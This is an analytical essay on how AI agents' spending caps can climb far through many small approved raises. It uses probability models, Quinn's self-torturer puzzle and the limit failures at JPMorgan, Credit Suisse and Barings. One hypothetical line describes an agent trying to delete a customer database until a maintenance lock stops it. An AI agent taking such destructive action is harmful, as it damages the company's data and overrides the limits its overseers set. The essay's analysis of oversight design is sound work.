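The effect also appears outside space missions. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that people who heard about harmless near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance or evacuate. Kirshner (2021) connects such choices with base-rate neglect in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*. People who neglect base rates give too much weight to the details of the case at hand and too little to how often such cases go wrong. A weekly budget form encourages this because it covers only one team and one week.

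But near misses don't always reassure people. According to Dillon's *Close encounters*, people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that the system avoided, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, tested this with a hurricane threat. People who had read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who had read nothing, while a near miss with a vivid reminder of the damage did not have this effect. The harmless version made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

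Evidence from real life is more mixed than the experimental evidence. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina. Many of them had evacuated before Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but the storm hit North Carolina instead. The false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reviews research on farm injuries, in which close calls made farmers more careful in some studies and less careful in others.

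The wording of a weekly report on agents could therefore matter a great deal. "No incidents this week" and "an agent tried to delete the customer database and a maintenance lock stopped it" can describe the same week. Recording the near miss also allows a better estimate of risk. If the company counted four near misses in 20 weeks, and judged that one in ten would normally end in harm, it could estimate the risk at about 2 percent a week. A count of zero harms would give it only an upper bound of 14 percent. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but people can debate it and improve it.

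### When a record justifies a raise

A clean record can justify a larger budget if the past weeks are good evidence about the next one. The agents should be running on the same model with similar tools and tasks, and the budget should have stayed near its present level for a while. If the supplier has just replaced the model, much of the record comes from a different agent. People must also have looked for both harm and failed attempts at it during those weeks, and enough time must have passed for slow damage to appear.

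The larger the possible loss, the longer the record has to be. Suppose the company tries a higher cap that brings a net benefit of $400 a week but might also allow a new kind of accident. If the accident would cost $2,000 to repair, the higher cap at least breaks even as long as the chance of an accident is no more than 20 percent a week. Fourteen clean weeks at that cap are enough to bring the upper bound on that chance below 20 percent. A trial of that length is realistic, and a company that insisted on more evidence might lose money.

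*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more formal version of such a trial for self-driving cars. In "confidence bootstrapping", developed in work by Bishop and colleagues, a company expands the use of its cars in stages. At each stage, the record so far must support a conservative prediction that the cars will operate safely for a limited period ahead. Exposure is small at first, when the evidence is weak, and grows only as fast as the evidence does. The worked case also starts small, but its cap grows on a schedule that doesn't depend on the evidence.

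No practical record is long enough to show that the risk of a rare and very expensive accident is tolerable. If the accident in the example would cost $200,000, the company could tolerate a chance of only 0.2 percent a week, and it would take 1,497 clean weeks, or almost 29 years, to show that the risk was that low. The company would have to base its argument on what the agents are able to do instead of on their record. Agents with no access to the customer database, for example, can't delete it, whether their budget is $1,000 a week or $50,000. With barriers like this, the remaining accidents may be small enough that a clean record of a few months would show the risk is tolerable.

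## Can a limit climb far when no single step looks risky?

An approver could weigh the agents' record correctly every week and still let the cap climb a long way, because each decision concerns only one raise. A few simple models, all based on the worked case of weekly 10 percent raises from $1,000, show how far the cap can climb and how much risk builds up.

### A rule with no upper bound

Suppose the company lets approvers grant any rise of 10 percent or less over the last cap, and sends anything larger to a full review. After n approvals, the cap is

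$1,000 × 1.1ⁿ.

Suppose an agent's spending cap starts at $1,000, and a rule allows one increase of up to 10% each week without further review. If every increase is the full 10%, the cap doubles about every seven weeks, reaches about $142,000 after 52 approvals, and passes $1 million at the 73rd. Every approval complies with the rule, although a single request to go from $1,000 to $142,000 would have gone to review. Because the rule compares each request only with the previous cap, it limits how fast the cap can rise but sets no maximum.

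A lower percentage slows the climb but doesn't stop it. Raises of 5 percent a week lead to about $12,600 after a year, and raises of 2 percent to about $2,800. But the number of requests matters as much as their size. A team that asked for 2 percent more every working day would reach about $172,000 in a year, compared with $142,000 for weekly raises of 10 percent. If the rule allowed raises of $100 a week instead of a percentage, the cap would take 27 years to reach $142,000, though it would still have no upper bound.

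The team would spend $1.4 million over the year instead of $52,000, and somebody would probably notice the bill. But a finance department reacts when spending becomes hard to justify, and the agents may become dangerous well before that.

### Small risks, many times over

Now suppose each raise has a small chance p of causing serious harm. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n raises causes harm is

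1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 52 raises carries an independent 0.5 percent risk of something going wrong, the chance of at least one problem is about 23 percent. Many approvers would accept a 0.5 percent risk, but few would knowingly accept a 23 percent one. If the risks all come from the same hidden fault, the total could be barely more than 0.5 percent. However the risks overlap, the total can't exceed their sum, which is 26 percent.

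It also matters whether the risk comes from raising the cap or from running the agents. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models the pace of AI development, similarly distinguishes a "step hazard", caused by rapid jumps in capability, from a "state hazard", caused by keeping systems running at the level they have reached. In its baseline calibration, the two contribute equally to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A pause ends the step hazard, but the state hazard continues and falls only as safety knowledge grows.

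If running the agents for a week carries a 0.5 percent risk whatever the cap, the company faces the same 23 percent risk over a year even if it never raises the cap. The calculation would then be an argument against using the agents. It is an argument against raising the cap only if the raises themselves cause the risk, for instance because each one lets the agents start more helpers than their shared tools have handled before.

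It may be more realistic to assume that the weekly risk grows with the cap. Suppose it is 0.01 percent at $1,000 and rises in proportion. No single raise then adds more than 0.13 percentage points to the weekly risk. Over the year of the climb, the chance of serious harm is about 13 percent, compared with 0.5 percent if the cap had stayed at $1,000. Even if the company then refused all further raises but left the cap at $142,000, the chance of serious harm in the second year would be over 50 percent.

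### An unknown danger point

The risk might also stay negligible up to some cap and then jump, perhaps because the agents overload a shared database or cause damage faster than anyone can react. Suppose this danger point lies somewhere between $1,000 and $1 million, and the approver considers it equally likely to be anywhere on a logarithmic scale. It is then as likely to lie between $1,000 and $2,000 as between $100,000 and $200,000. Judged in advance, each raise of 10 percent has the same chance of crossing it:

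ln 1.1 / ln 1,000 ≈ 1.4 percent.

The danger point can lie within only one step, so the chance of crossing it is the sum of the chances for each step. For 52 raises, the total is about 72 percent.

An approver who knows that the cap hasn't crossed the danger point yet can rule out the range below the current cap. The danger point must then lie in the part that remains, which shrinks with every raise. At a cap of c dollars, the chance that the next raise crosses it is

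ln 1.1 / ln(1,000,000 / c).

| Approvals so far | Cap | Chance of having crossed, judged in advance | Chance that the next raise crosses, if none has yet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0% | 1.4% |
| 10 | $2,594 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 20 | $6,727 | 28% | 1.9% |
| 30 | $17,449 | 41% | 2.4% |
| 40 | $45,259 | 55% | 3.1% |
| 52 | $142,043 | 72% | 4.9% |

In this model, a longer clean record makes the next raise more dangerous, while the approver probably feels safer each week. Under the rule of three, a longer clean record points to a lower risk, because the rule assumes the risk is constant.

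The increase in the last column comes from assuming that a danger point definitely exists below $1 million. An approver who thinks there is only an even chance of one should initially put the chance at 0.7 percent for each raise, or 36 percent for all 52 combined. The chance at the last raise would then be about 1.1 percent instead of 4.7 percent.

The last column also assumes that a crossing would be obvious. If a crossing could easily go unnoticed for a year, then after 52 raises the approver should still assume a close to 72 percent chance that the cap is in the dangerous range.

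Raising the limit from $1,000 to $142,000 carries the same 72 percent chance of crossing the danger point whether the company does it in small steps or a single jump. But if a crossing gives a clear warning and does little damage, a company that moves in steps of 10 percent can stop within 10 percent of the danger point, while one that jumps may overshoot it by a factor of more than 100. This is a good argument for gradual raises, as long as the company can recover from the first accident. Plaut (2025) points out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that learning by trial and error assumes that later gains can make up for early mistakes. Plaut recommends inaction when a mistake would be irreparable and the evidence is insufficient.

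Some steps toward an unknown threshold don't call for caution, though. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) models someone who draws down a reserve without knowing where its tipping point lies. In some cases the best plan is to take a large amount immediately, because the person would not regret it even if it triggered the tipping point. Similarly, a company needn't hesitate to raise an agent's budget if it would still want the larger budget after that budget led to an accident.

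### The ratchet condition

The models so far assume that the cap never falls. This can be true even if no one opposes cuts. Teams that reach the cap ask to raise it, but a team that uses only half its budget has no reason to ask for a lower one.

A cap under this condition follows the team's busiest weeks instead of its average ones. Suppose the team needs $1,000 in nine weeks out of ten and $2,000 in the tenth, with no long-term growth. If the cap starts at $1,000 and the team asks for another 10 percent only when it runs short, the cap will reach $2,144 after eight busy weeks and stay there. That is nearly twice the average need of $1,100.

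But in this example the climb ends. The cap keeps rising only if the agents also spend whatever they are given. That is quite plausible for a team of coding agents, which can nearly always run more tests or try several fixes in parallel.

One scheduled cut greatly reduces both spending and risk. After 26 approvals, the cap is about $11,900. If the company then returns it to $1,000 and resumes the weekly raises, the cap ends the year at about $11,900 instead of $142,000, and the team spends about $218,000 instead of $1.4 million. In the danger-point model, the chance of a crossing falls from 72 to 36 percent, because the second half of the year only repeats caps that the agents have already had.

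A smaller cut achieves much less. If the company halves the cap in the middle of the year, the final figure is also half as large, about $71,000, and the cap returns to its earlier level in a little over seven weeks. Any cut also has a downside if the agents were doing useful work, and it achieves nothing if the approver treats the old cap as normal and restores it in one step.

### Quinn's puzzle

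In these models, an approver who could see the true risk of each raise might well refuse some. Philosophers have debated a harder case, described in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990), in which every step seems worth taking even to someone who knows where the series leads.

A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between neighboring ones. Each week he may try out various settings, but he must then return to his previous one and either stay there or advance one step and receive $10,000. He can never undo an advance.

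Every week he has the same good reason to advance, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. But if he always advances, he will end up with $10 million and in such pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call such preferences intransitive. The usual objection to them, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), is that a person who has them can pay for one trade after another and finish with what they had at the start, minus the money.

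Each week, the approver in the worked case also weighs an obvious benefit against a change too small to worry about. Quinn's ban on going back is the strictest kind of ratchet. Even a single person with stable preferences, or a company whose members agree on everything, can take the same path.

The puzzle resembles the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Asgeirsson recounts a legal example in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*. If the law requires the state to prosecute people "within a reasonable time", one more day never seems to make a delay unreasonable, yet some delays are plainly too long.

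"A safe budget" similarly has no precise upper limit. University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) observes that the reasons behind a numerical target are often too vague to rule out a small increase. The company's reviewers presumably had reasons for choosing a cap of around $1,000, but those reasons probably didn't rule out $1,100.

Luke Elson argued in 2016 that Quinn's puzzle is simply a sorites, because there is no sharp point at which advancing the dial stops being worth the money. Asgeirsson disagrees. In a sorites, people accept the later steps only because they accepted earlier ones that were very similar, but the self-torturer can examine any step by itself and find that it is worth taking.

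On this distinction, the approver in the worked case is reasoning as in a sorites. They accept $2,200 because $2,000 was fine, and they accepted $2,000 because $1,800 was fine. Only the original $1,000 limit was reviewed, and the similarity between each limit and the next can't justify applying that review's conclusion to $142,000. An approver who assessed every raise from scratch would avoid this mistake, but might still find every raise worthwhile and end up in the self-torturer's position.

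### The replies

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, explain how. If the self-torturer tried the settings many times in different orders and described each one, he might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 percent. For the next setting, the figures might be 96 and 4 percent. Because the first and last settings feel so different, the figures must change somewhere in between. He should therefore expect slightly more pain at some settings than at adjacent ones, and at some point another $10,000 won't be worth the extra pain.

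This reply applies well to budgets, because companies can count errors and near misses, but such small differences are hard to measure. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, reliably telling 3.7 percent from 4 percent takes about 65,000 trials at each setting. No company will get that many from one week at $2,000 and another at $2,200. Telling 3.7 percent from 20 percent takes only about 58 trials at each setting. A company could therefore learn that its agents make many more errors at $20,000 than at $1,000 without learning which raise caused the increase.

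Voorhoeve and Binmore reach a similar conclusion by logic alone in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006). They note that if setting 0 causes no discomfort, and every setting feels the same as the one before, then setting 1,000 causes no discomfort either. That contradicts the story, so at least one step must make a difference.

They then consider a version of the puzzle in which each step hurts very slightly more but still seems worth $10,000. They think people who keep advancing are using a common shortcut, which is to ignore the respect in which two options are similar and decide on the one in which they clearly differ. Neighboring settings cause similar pain but differ by $10,000, so people choose the money every time. Amos Tversky used such options in experiments to lead people into circular preferences. When he told them what they had done,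 they typically thought they had made a mistake.

Of all the replies, this diagnosis seems to fit budget approvals best. The risk at $2,200 looks much like the risk at $2,000, while the difference between finished and unfinished work is obvious. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest valuing each setting against a fixed baseline, in an order that keeps similar settings apart. In their example, a person might need $60,000 at setting 0 to be as well off as at setting 11. The same person might pay $50,000 to stay at setting 0 rather than move to setting 749, even though setting 749 comes with $7.49 million. Setting 11 is clearly better than setting 749, but comparing neighboring settings would never have shown this. An approver can do the same by asking what the company would gain and risk at $142,000 compared with $1,000.

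Tenenbaum and Raffman object that Arntzenius and McCarthy's solution fails when every step carries the same independent risk. If each cigarette has the same tiny chance of causing a cancerous mutation and gives the same pleasure, then every decision to smoke is identical. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person with stable preferences should smoke all of them or none, yet smoking a few and then quitting seems sensible.

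Their own solution is that some goals concern a whole period and don't settle what to do at any particular moment. A person writing a book has to work on it often enough, but no single afternoon is essential. Similarly, the self-torturer has to stop early enough but doesn't have to stop at any particular setting. A series of choices can therefore be irrational even if no single choice in it is.

A company may well want to keep the chance of serious harm from its budget raises below 5 percent a year. If each raise carries a 0.5 percent chance, it can approve ten a year. An eleventh would push the total above 5 percent, even though it is no riskier than the others. An approver who looks only at the current raise therefore can't tell whether approving it would break the goal.

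Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an "amnesiac" self-torturer, who doesn't remember the earlier steps and has no reason to expect more. He seems reasonable at every step but ends up in the same agony. A new approver who sees only the current cap and this week's spending is in much the same position. The approver isn't to blame, because whoever designed the approval form left out the information that would have made the mistake visible.

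Quinn's solution was for the self-torturer to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even when one more step looks attractive. Several later philosophers have defended versions of this idea, including Michael Bratman, who argues that people should take their plans seriously and consider how they will look back on a decision to abandon them. For a budget, this would mean setting a cap at the outset. An approver will find the first raise beyond that cap as convincing as the last one before it, so the company has to treat the cap as binding even though it is somewhat arbitrary.

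Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, calls the usual account of the puzzle "very misleading" and argues that it obscures a neglected part of what it means to choose well. In that account, a series of rational choices leads the self-torturer to an option that serves his preferences worse than his starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreou holds in later work that people judge options as acceptable or unacceptable, as well as preferring some to others. When preferences run in a circle, every option is worse than some other one, but a person can still avoid the unacceptable ones.

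This would be useful to a company that can't rank 50 possible caps. It might not know whether $3,000 is better than $3,300, but it could still reject any cap under which the agents could do $1 million of damage before anyone checked on them.

### Looking safe and being safe

Budgets differ from Quinn's device in two ways that make the problem easier. A company can lower a cap, although it may not be able to reverse damage already done. It can also measure both the benefits and the expected damage in dollars, while the self-torturer has to weigh money against pain.

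Let v(k) be the expected value to the company of stopping after k raises, counting both the useful work and the possible damage. Then

v(52) − v(0) = [v(1) − v(0)] + [v(2) − v(1)] + … + [v(52) − v(51)].

If the whole climb makes the company worse off, the left side is negative, so at least one of the 52 terms on the right must be negative too. This means at least one raise was a bad decision, whether or not anyone could have identified it. On this reasoning, a climb can easily be too risky even when no step looks risky, but not if every raise is actually worth its expected cost.

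In the danger-point model, the first raise lets the team spend another $100 a week and has a 1.4 percent chance of crossing the danger point. If a crossing would cost $2,000 to repair, the expected loss is about $28. If each extra dollar buys two dollars' worth of work, the raise covers that loss within a week. But if a crossing would cost $2 million, the expected loss is about $27,600, and covering it would take more than five years. The request looks the same in both cases because it doesn't include the cost of a crossing.

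The argument works only if the company's sole aim is to maximize expected value. A company that also wants to limit its total risk over the year, as in the 5 percent example, could reject a series of raises even if each one was worth its expected cost.

An approver can also miss harm that falls outside their own team. Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which many people each do something that seems to make no difference, but the overall result is bad. If 100 teams share a database and each gets an extra $100 a week, the combined budget rises by $10,000 a week, though no approver has seen a request for more than $100. Each approver might judge the increase worthwhile because they leave out the strain on the database.

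### What makes the climb stop

The climb to $142,000 depends on the assumptions of the worked case. It would stop if the agents ran out of useful things to do and no longer spent their full cap. It would also stop if the raises shrank quickly enough. If the first raise were 10 percent, the second 9 percent, the third 8.1 percent and so on, the cap would never pass about $2,650.

Occasional refusals don't stop the cap from climbing. If the approver turned down half of the requests at random, the cap would typically still reach about $11,900 after a year and keep rising, because the team could ask again the following week. Refusals end the climb only if they become more likely as the cap rises, and an approver who judges each request against the last cap has no reason to become stricter.

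An accident can also end the climb, if people notice the accident and connect it with the budget. Finding the danger point this way may be acceptable when the damage costs $2,000, but not when it costs $2 million.

Most of these stopping points have nothing to do with safety. The agents' workload might level off at $5,000 a week or at $500,000, and the danger point could be above or below either figure. To stop the climb for safety reasons, the company has to compare the cap with something that doesn't move when the cap does, such as a fixed maximum or the baseline in a cumulative review. A fixed maximum can still be too high or too low, but at least someone has to decide what it should be.

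## What happened when banks let trading limits stretch?

Banks have long set fixed limits on risks, such as the amount a trading desk is likely to lose in a day or the amount the bank could lose if a client fails to pay. Risk managers who don't report to the traders watch these limits and are supposed to make sure someone acts when exposure exceeds them. At JPMorgan in 2012 and Credit Suisse in 2020 and 2021, exposure stayed above important limits for months, and each bank lost billions of dollars. At Barings, head office put no limit on the money it sent to a subsidiary in Singapore, and the bank collapsed in 1995.

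People at all three banks approved things that made the losses larger, as the approver in the worked case might. They also left limits unchanged while exposure exceeded them, and some of them were deceived, but only the approvals match the worked case directly.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the perceived risk that companies will not repay their debts. One of these traders became known in the market as the "London Whale". According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013), the portfolio's face value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, then tripled to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

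The bank's best-known limits used value at risk, an estimate of the most that a portfolio is likely to lose in a day under normal conditions. The limit was $95 million for the Chief Investment Office and $125 million for the whole bank. In January 2012, the office's growing risk pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days in a row. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved raising the bank's limit to $140 million until January 31. The 12 percent increase was slightly larger than one weekly raise in the worked case.

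On January 30, the bank approved a new model for calculating the office's value at risk. The figure fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not sold anything. The office was now well within its limit and could take more risk.

The old model may have had faults, but the new one was worse. To run it, staff had to copy data by hand between spreadsheets. JPMorgan's task force later found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved an estimate of how much prices moved. The bank dropped the model in May and corrected the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

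The office was also breaching limits that nobody had increased. The Subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. One limit restricted how much the portfolio's value could change when the cost of insuring corporate debt moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The office exceeded it by 100 percent in January, 270 percent in early February and more than 1,000 percent by mid-April. Traders and risk managers often responded by questioning the risk measures. When a separate calculation suggested that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, the office's head of market risk dismissed the result as "garbage", but the bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

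The Subcommittee also found that the traders had started to value their positions more favorably, which concealed more than $400 million of losses by mid-March. So Dimon and Hogan's 12 percent increase explains very little of the disaster. The new model gave the traders far more room, and other breaches continued without anyone formally approving a higher limit.

### Credit Suisse and its largest client

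Credit Suisse's losses came from a single client, Archegos, which managed the personal fortune of a former hedge fund manager, Bill Hwang. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) is the work of the law firm Paul, Weiss, which interviewed staff and collected more than 10 million documents and other records for a committee of the bank's board. (The board had an interest in finding the fault at lower levels, though the figures in the report don't depend on who was to blame.)

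Archegos bet on shares mainly through swaps, in which the bank paid it the gains on a set of shares and collected the losses. Archegos deposited money, called margin, which the bank could use to cover its own losses if Archegos failed to pay. A lower margin therefore let Archegos make larger bets and exposed the bank to more risk.

In 2019, Archegos asked for lower margins, arguing that a competitor offered them. Credit Suisse cut the standard rate on new swaps from an average of 20 percent to 7.5 percent. A deposit of $100 million would support swaps on $500 million of shares at the old rate and $1.33 billion at the new one.

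The decision wasn't obviously reckless. At the time, Archegos was mostly using its swaps to bet on falling prices, which partly offset its other positions, and the bank calculated that the total margin was almost three times its potential loss in a severe market crash. The bank could also raise the margin later. By the end of February 2020, Archegos was betting heavily on rising prices, so the original reasoning no longer applied, but the bank didn't restore the old rates. The margin was also fixed in dollars, so it covered a smaller percentage of each position as stock prices rose. If a position doubled in value, a margin of 7.5 percent became 3.75 percent.

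The credit-risk department had two main limits for Archegos. One was on potential exposure, an estimate of how much the bank might lose if the client defaulted, leaving out the most unlikely 5 percent of outcomes. The other was on scenario exposure, the estimated loss in a specified market fall.

| Date | Exposure | Limit | What the bank did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2020 | Potential exposure above $200 million | $20 million | Asked the staff who dealt with Archegos whether they were comfortable with its margins; they said yes |
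| July 22, 2020 | Scenario exposure of $828 million | $250 million | Discussed a new margin system, but never introduced it |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure just under $530 million | $20 million | Included Archegos on an internal list of breaches |
| September 1, 2020 | Scenario exposure nearly twice the limit, under a milder scenario | $250 million | Kept using the milder scenario until February |
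| February 2021 | Still above both limits | $50 million potential, $500 million scenario | Had just raised both limits |

Credit Suisse changed how it measured risk, as JPMorgan had with its new model. It had been testing its exposure to Archegos against a "Severe Equity Crash" scenario, which put the exposure at almost three and a half times the limit. The staff who dealt with Archegos argued for a milder "Bad Week" scenario, because the client held shares in large companies that were easy to sell and the bank could end the swaps on any day. The credit-risk department agreed. Under the new scenario, Archegos was still over the limit, but by much less.

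The bank also raised some limits outright. In late 2020, while the bank was moving Archegos's swaps from one British subsidiary to another, a senior risk officer approved a temporary increase in the scenario risk that the first subsidiary could carry. The second subsidiary already had a higher limit, $800 million, but Archegos exceeded that too as soon as its swaps arrived. In its annual review in January 2021, the credit-risk department lowered Archegos's credit rating but recommended a higher limit on potential exposure. The bank's guidelines allowed at most $10 million for a client with the new rating, but the investment bank's chief risk officer approved an increase from $20 million to $50 million. The scenario limit also doubled.

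These last increases resemble the approvals in the worked case, except that the company's agents stop at their cap and must wait for permission to spend more. Archegos had been far above its limits for months before the bank raised them, so the bank was mostly approving risk it was already taking.

### Two meetings and a payment

Credit Suisse had received a warning in March 2020, when another client, Malachite, exceeded the same two kinds of limit and then defaulted, costing the bank $214 million. The board demanded an investigation, and the bank set up a committee of senior executives to examine clients that brought large risks for little revenue.

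The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020. The head of the client-facing business's own risk team said it had already agreed on steps to deal with the breaches and that Archegos had never missed a request for margin. The committee asked the credit-risk department to report any changes and to bring Archegos back at a future meeting, but it didn't set a date and didn't take up the case again for almost six months.

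Meanwhile, the bank kept reducing the amount it wanted Archegos to deposit. In February 2021, engineers calculated that Archegos would have to deposit another $3 billion if the rules for its other trades also applied to its swaps. The head of the risk team, who had previously worked in sales and dealt with Archegos as a client, asked an analyst for less strict rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion. Separately, the credit-risk department proposed an immediate $1 billion, but the client-facing staff objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business." They asked for $750 million and got $500 million, mostly by reclassifying money that Archegos already had at the bank.

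By the committee's second meeting, on March 8, Archegos had $20 billion of swap positions, four times as much as the next-largest client. The committee decided to move it to the gentler rules within a couple of weeks. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for $250 million.

Archegos ignored the proposal and began to withdraw spare money from the bank. Staff had recently begun requiring approval from both the client-facing business and the credit-risk department for any payment to Archegos. Between March 11 and 19, both approved payments totaling $2.4 billion. The bank may have had no legal right to withhold that money, but it could have demanded more margin on three days' notice. Archegos's largest holdings then fell sharply, it defaulted on March 26, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

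Requiring approval therefore made little difference on its own, because the two groups who considered each payment were both trying to keep the client. Junior risk staff did raise concerns, and one analyst warned that if other banks also demanded more margin, Archegos might have to sell everything at once. Credit Suisse's investigators found no evidence of fraud or ill intent among the bank's staff, and concluded that people had the information they needed but failed to act on it.

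### What London thought it was funding

Barings was a British merchant bank more than 230 years old. Nick Leeson ran its futures business in Singapore, where he was supposed to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Managers considered the business almost risk-free because every purchase on one exchange should have matched a sale on the other. But Leeson was making large unauthorized bets on Japanese shares and bonds and hiding the losses in a secret account.

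Nick Leeson's hidden losses at Barings Bank passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, then reached £827 million after the bank collapsed on February 26, 1995. The Board of Banking Supervision published its official inquiry, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), less than five months later, and the government summarized the findings in Parliament the same day (Hansard, 1995).

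Exchanges require traders to deposit money against possible losses, and Leeson got most of this money from London. The Independent reported that total funding had reached £742 million by the time Barings failed. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), that was about twice the group's capital, and management had set no limit on the funding.

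Managers in London generally seem to have believed they were lending to clients who wanted to trade. They did not ask why they were apparently lending clients more than £300 million when the clients had put up only about £31 million as security. The credit committee never formally reviewed the loans, and nobody compared the requests with any known trading position. The Board of Banking Supervision concluded that anyone who examined the information behind the requests should have discovered that it was meaningless.

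Of the three cases, this one is most like a budget request with a one-line reason. Barings' managers in London received a request with a plausible explanation, and they sent the money. The explanation was false, but an approver can't know that without checking. In a later High Court case about the auditors' role, a judge found that management had kept paying "without any serious attempt" to find out why Leeson needed the money, according to BCR Publishing's *High Court finds Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audit of Barings*. An earlier judgment disqualified three directors from running companies for four to six years. The University of Zurich's *Directors’ Duties* reports that the reasons included their failure to challenge requests for money on an "increasingly massive scale".

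Investigators disagreed about whether Barings' managers in London had sincerely believed that Leeson's trading earned very good returns with little or no risk. Inspectors in Singapore, whose findings The Independent quoted, thought this implausible. The inspectors also pointed out that Barings found the secret account within hours of Leeson's disappearance, after failing to notice it for three years.

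In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors criticized an arrangement that let Leeson both trade and supervise the office that recorded his trades, but the bank did not change it in time. By January 1995, an executive named Hawes was increasingly worried about figures from Singapore that nobody could reconcile, and The Independent recounts that he decided to go there on February 6. At one point early that month, Leeson had recovered everything he had lost since New Year. Most of the year's net losses came in the last two weeks of February.

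As the Reserve Bank of Australia observed, Barings might have survived if its hidden losses had been discovered at the end of 1994. They were then a little over £200 million, against about £350 million of capital. Three quarters of the final trading loss came in the next two months, and a quarter of all the losses came on a single day.

British banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before taking on any exposure larger than 25 percent of their capital. In 1993 the Bank of England gave Barings an "informal concession" on this rule, and it took almost two years to restore the limit. The Board of Banking Supervision called the concession an error of judgment but could not determine whether the delay contributed to Barings' collapse.

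### Approved, tolerated and hidden

| Bank | Approved | Tolerated | Hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan | A temporary 12 percent increase in the bankwide limit; a new risk model | More than 330 breaches of limits and warning levels in four months | Losses of more than $400 million by mid-March 2012 |
| Credit Suisse | Lower margins; a milder scenario; one temporary and two lasting increases in 2020 and 2021 | Scenario exposure above the limit almost every week from July 2020 | Probably the full size of Archegos's positions at other banks |
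| Barings | Repeated transfers to Singapore; the Bank of England's concession | Loans to supposed clients with little security; the auditors' unheeded warning | Leeson's trades and losses |

The first column contains few increases in limits, and none of these banks approved a long series of small ones. JPMorgan raised its bankwide limit slightly, for about a week. Credit Suisse more than doubled one of its limits in a single step. Barings made many transfers but had no limit on them. These cases are therefore weak evidence that many small approved increases can add up to a dangerous limit, and much stronger evidence that people under commercial pressure will work around a limit that is still formally in place.

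The difference partly comes from the kind of limit. JPMorgan's and Credit Suisse's limits worked like alerts, so trading could continue after a breach without a formal decision. With hard limits, like the one in the worked case, the banks might have had far fewer tolerated breaches and far more approved increases. The approvals would have left a record of who agreed to what, but they wouldn't necessarily have prevented the losses, as NASA's repeated waivers before the Challenger disaster suggest.

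### Changing the measure

JPMorgan's new model had a much larger effect than its approved increase. Suppose a measure records a fraction k of some underlying risk R, and the bank limits the measured figure to C. The most risk that the limit allows is then

R = C / k.

Halving k has the same effect as doubling C. The Chief Investment Office's limit stayed at $95 million, but under the new model it allowed positions whose risk the old model would have measured at about $190 million. In the worked case, doubling C would take eight weekly raises.

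If JPMorgan had kept the permitted risk the same when it changed the model, it would have cut the limit to about $47.5 million, and the office's $66 million would still have been a breach. At Credit Suisse, the milder scenario reduced Archegos's calculated exposure from almost three and a half times the limit to almost twice the limit. This had about the same effect as raising the $250 million limit to more than $400 million, but the official limit stayed the same for another five months.

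A bank can have good reason to change a risk measure, because risk models do have errors. Credit Suisse's staff had some reason to distrust their figures for potential exposure, since the bank had changed the calculation in January 2020 and people doubted the results for all clients. But they kept discounting the warnings instead of settling whether the new figures were right. Both banks also adopted a more lenient measure when a client or a desk was already over its limit, which is when the people involved have the strongest reason to prefer one. An independent reviewer might have been harder to persuade that the change was justified.

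The agents' budget could grow in the same way without an increase request:

- If the company replaced a single $1,000 cap for the whole team with a $1,000 cap for each of ten agents, total spending could reach $10,000 a week.
- If it replaced the weekly cap with $4,000 a month, the agents could spend the full $4,000 in one day.
- If the supplier halved its prices, $1,000 would buy twice as many model requests, and nobody at the company would have decided anything.

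In each example, an approver who checked the record of raises would find none. Comparing the current cap with the baseline might not reveal the change either, because the two figures could be identical or measure different things. The comparison works only if a given figure stands for the same amount of activity in both caps.

### Missing banks and personal motives

We know about these three cases because they ended in huge losses. As with the shuttle disasters, we can't tell from them how often limits stretch without harm, because nobody commissions a long investigation when nothing goes wrong. Firms often have good reasons to raise a limit, such as more capital or better hedges.

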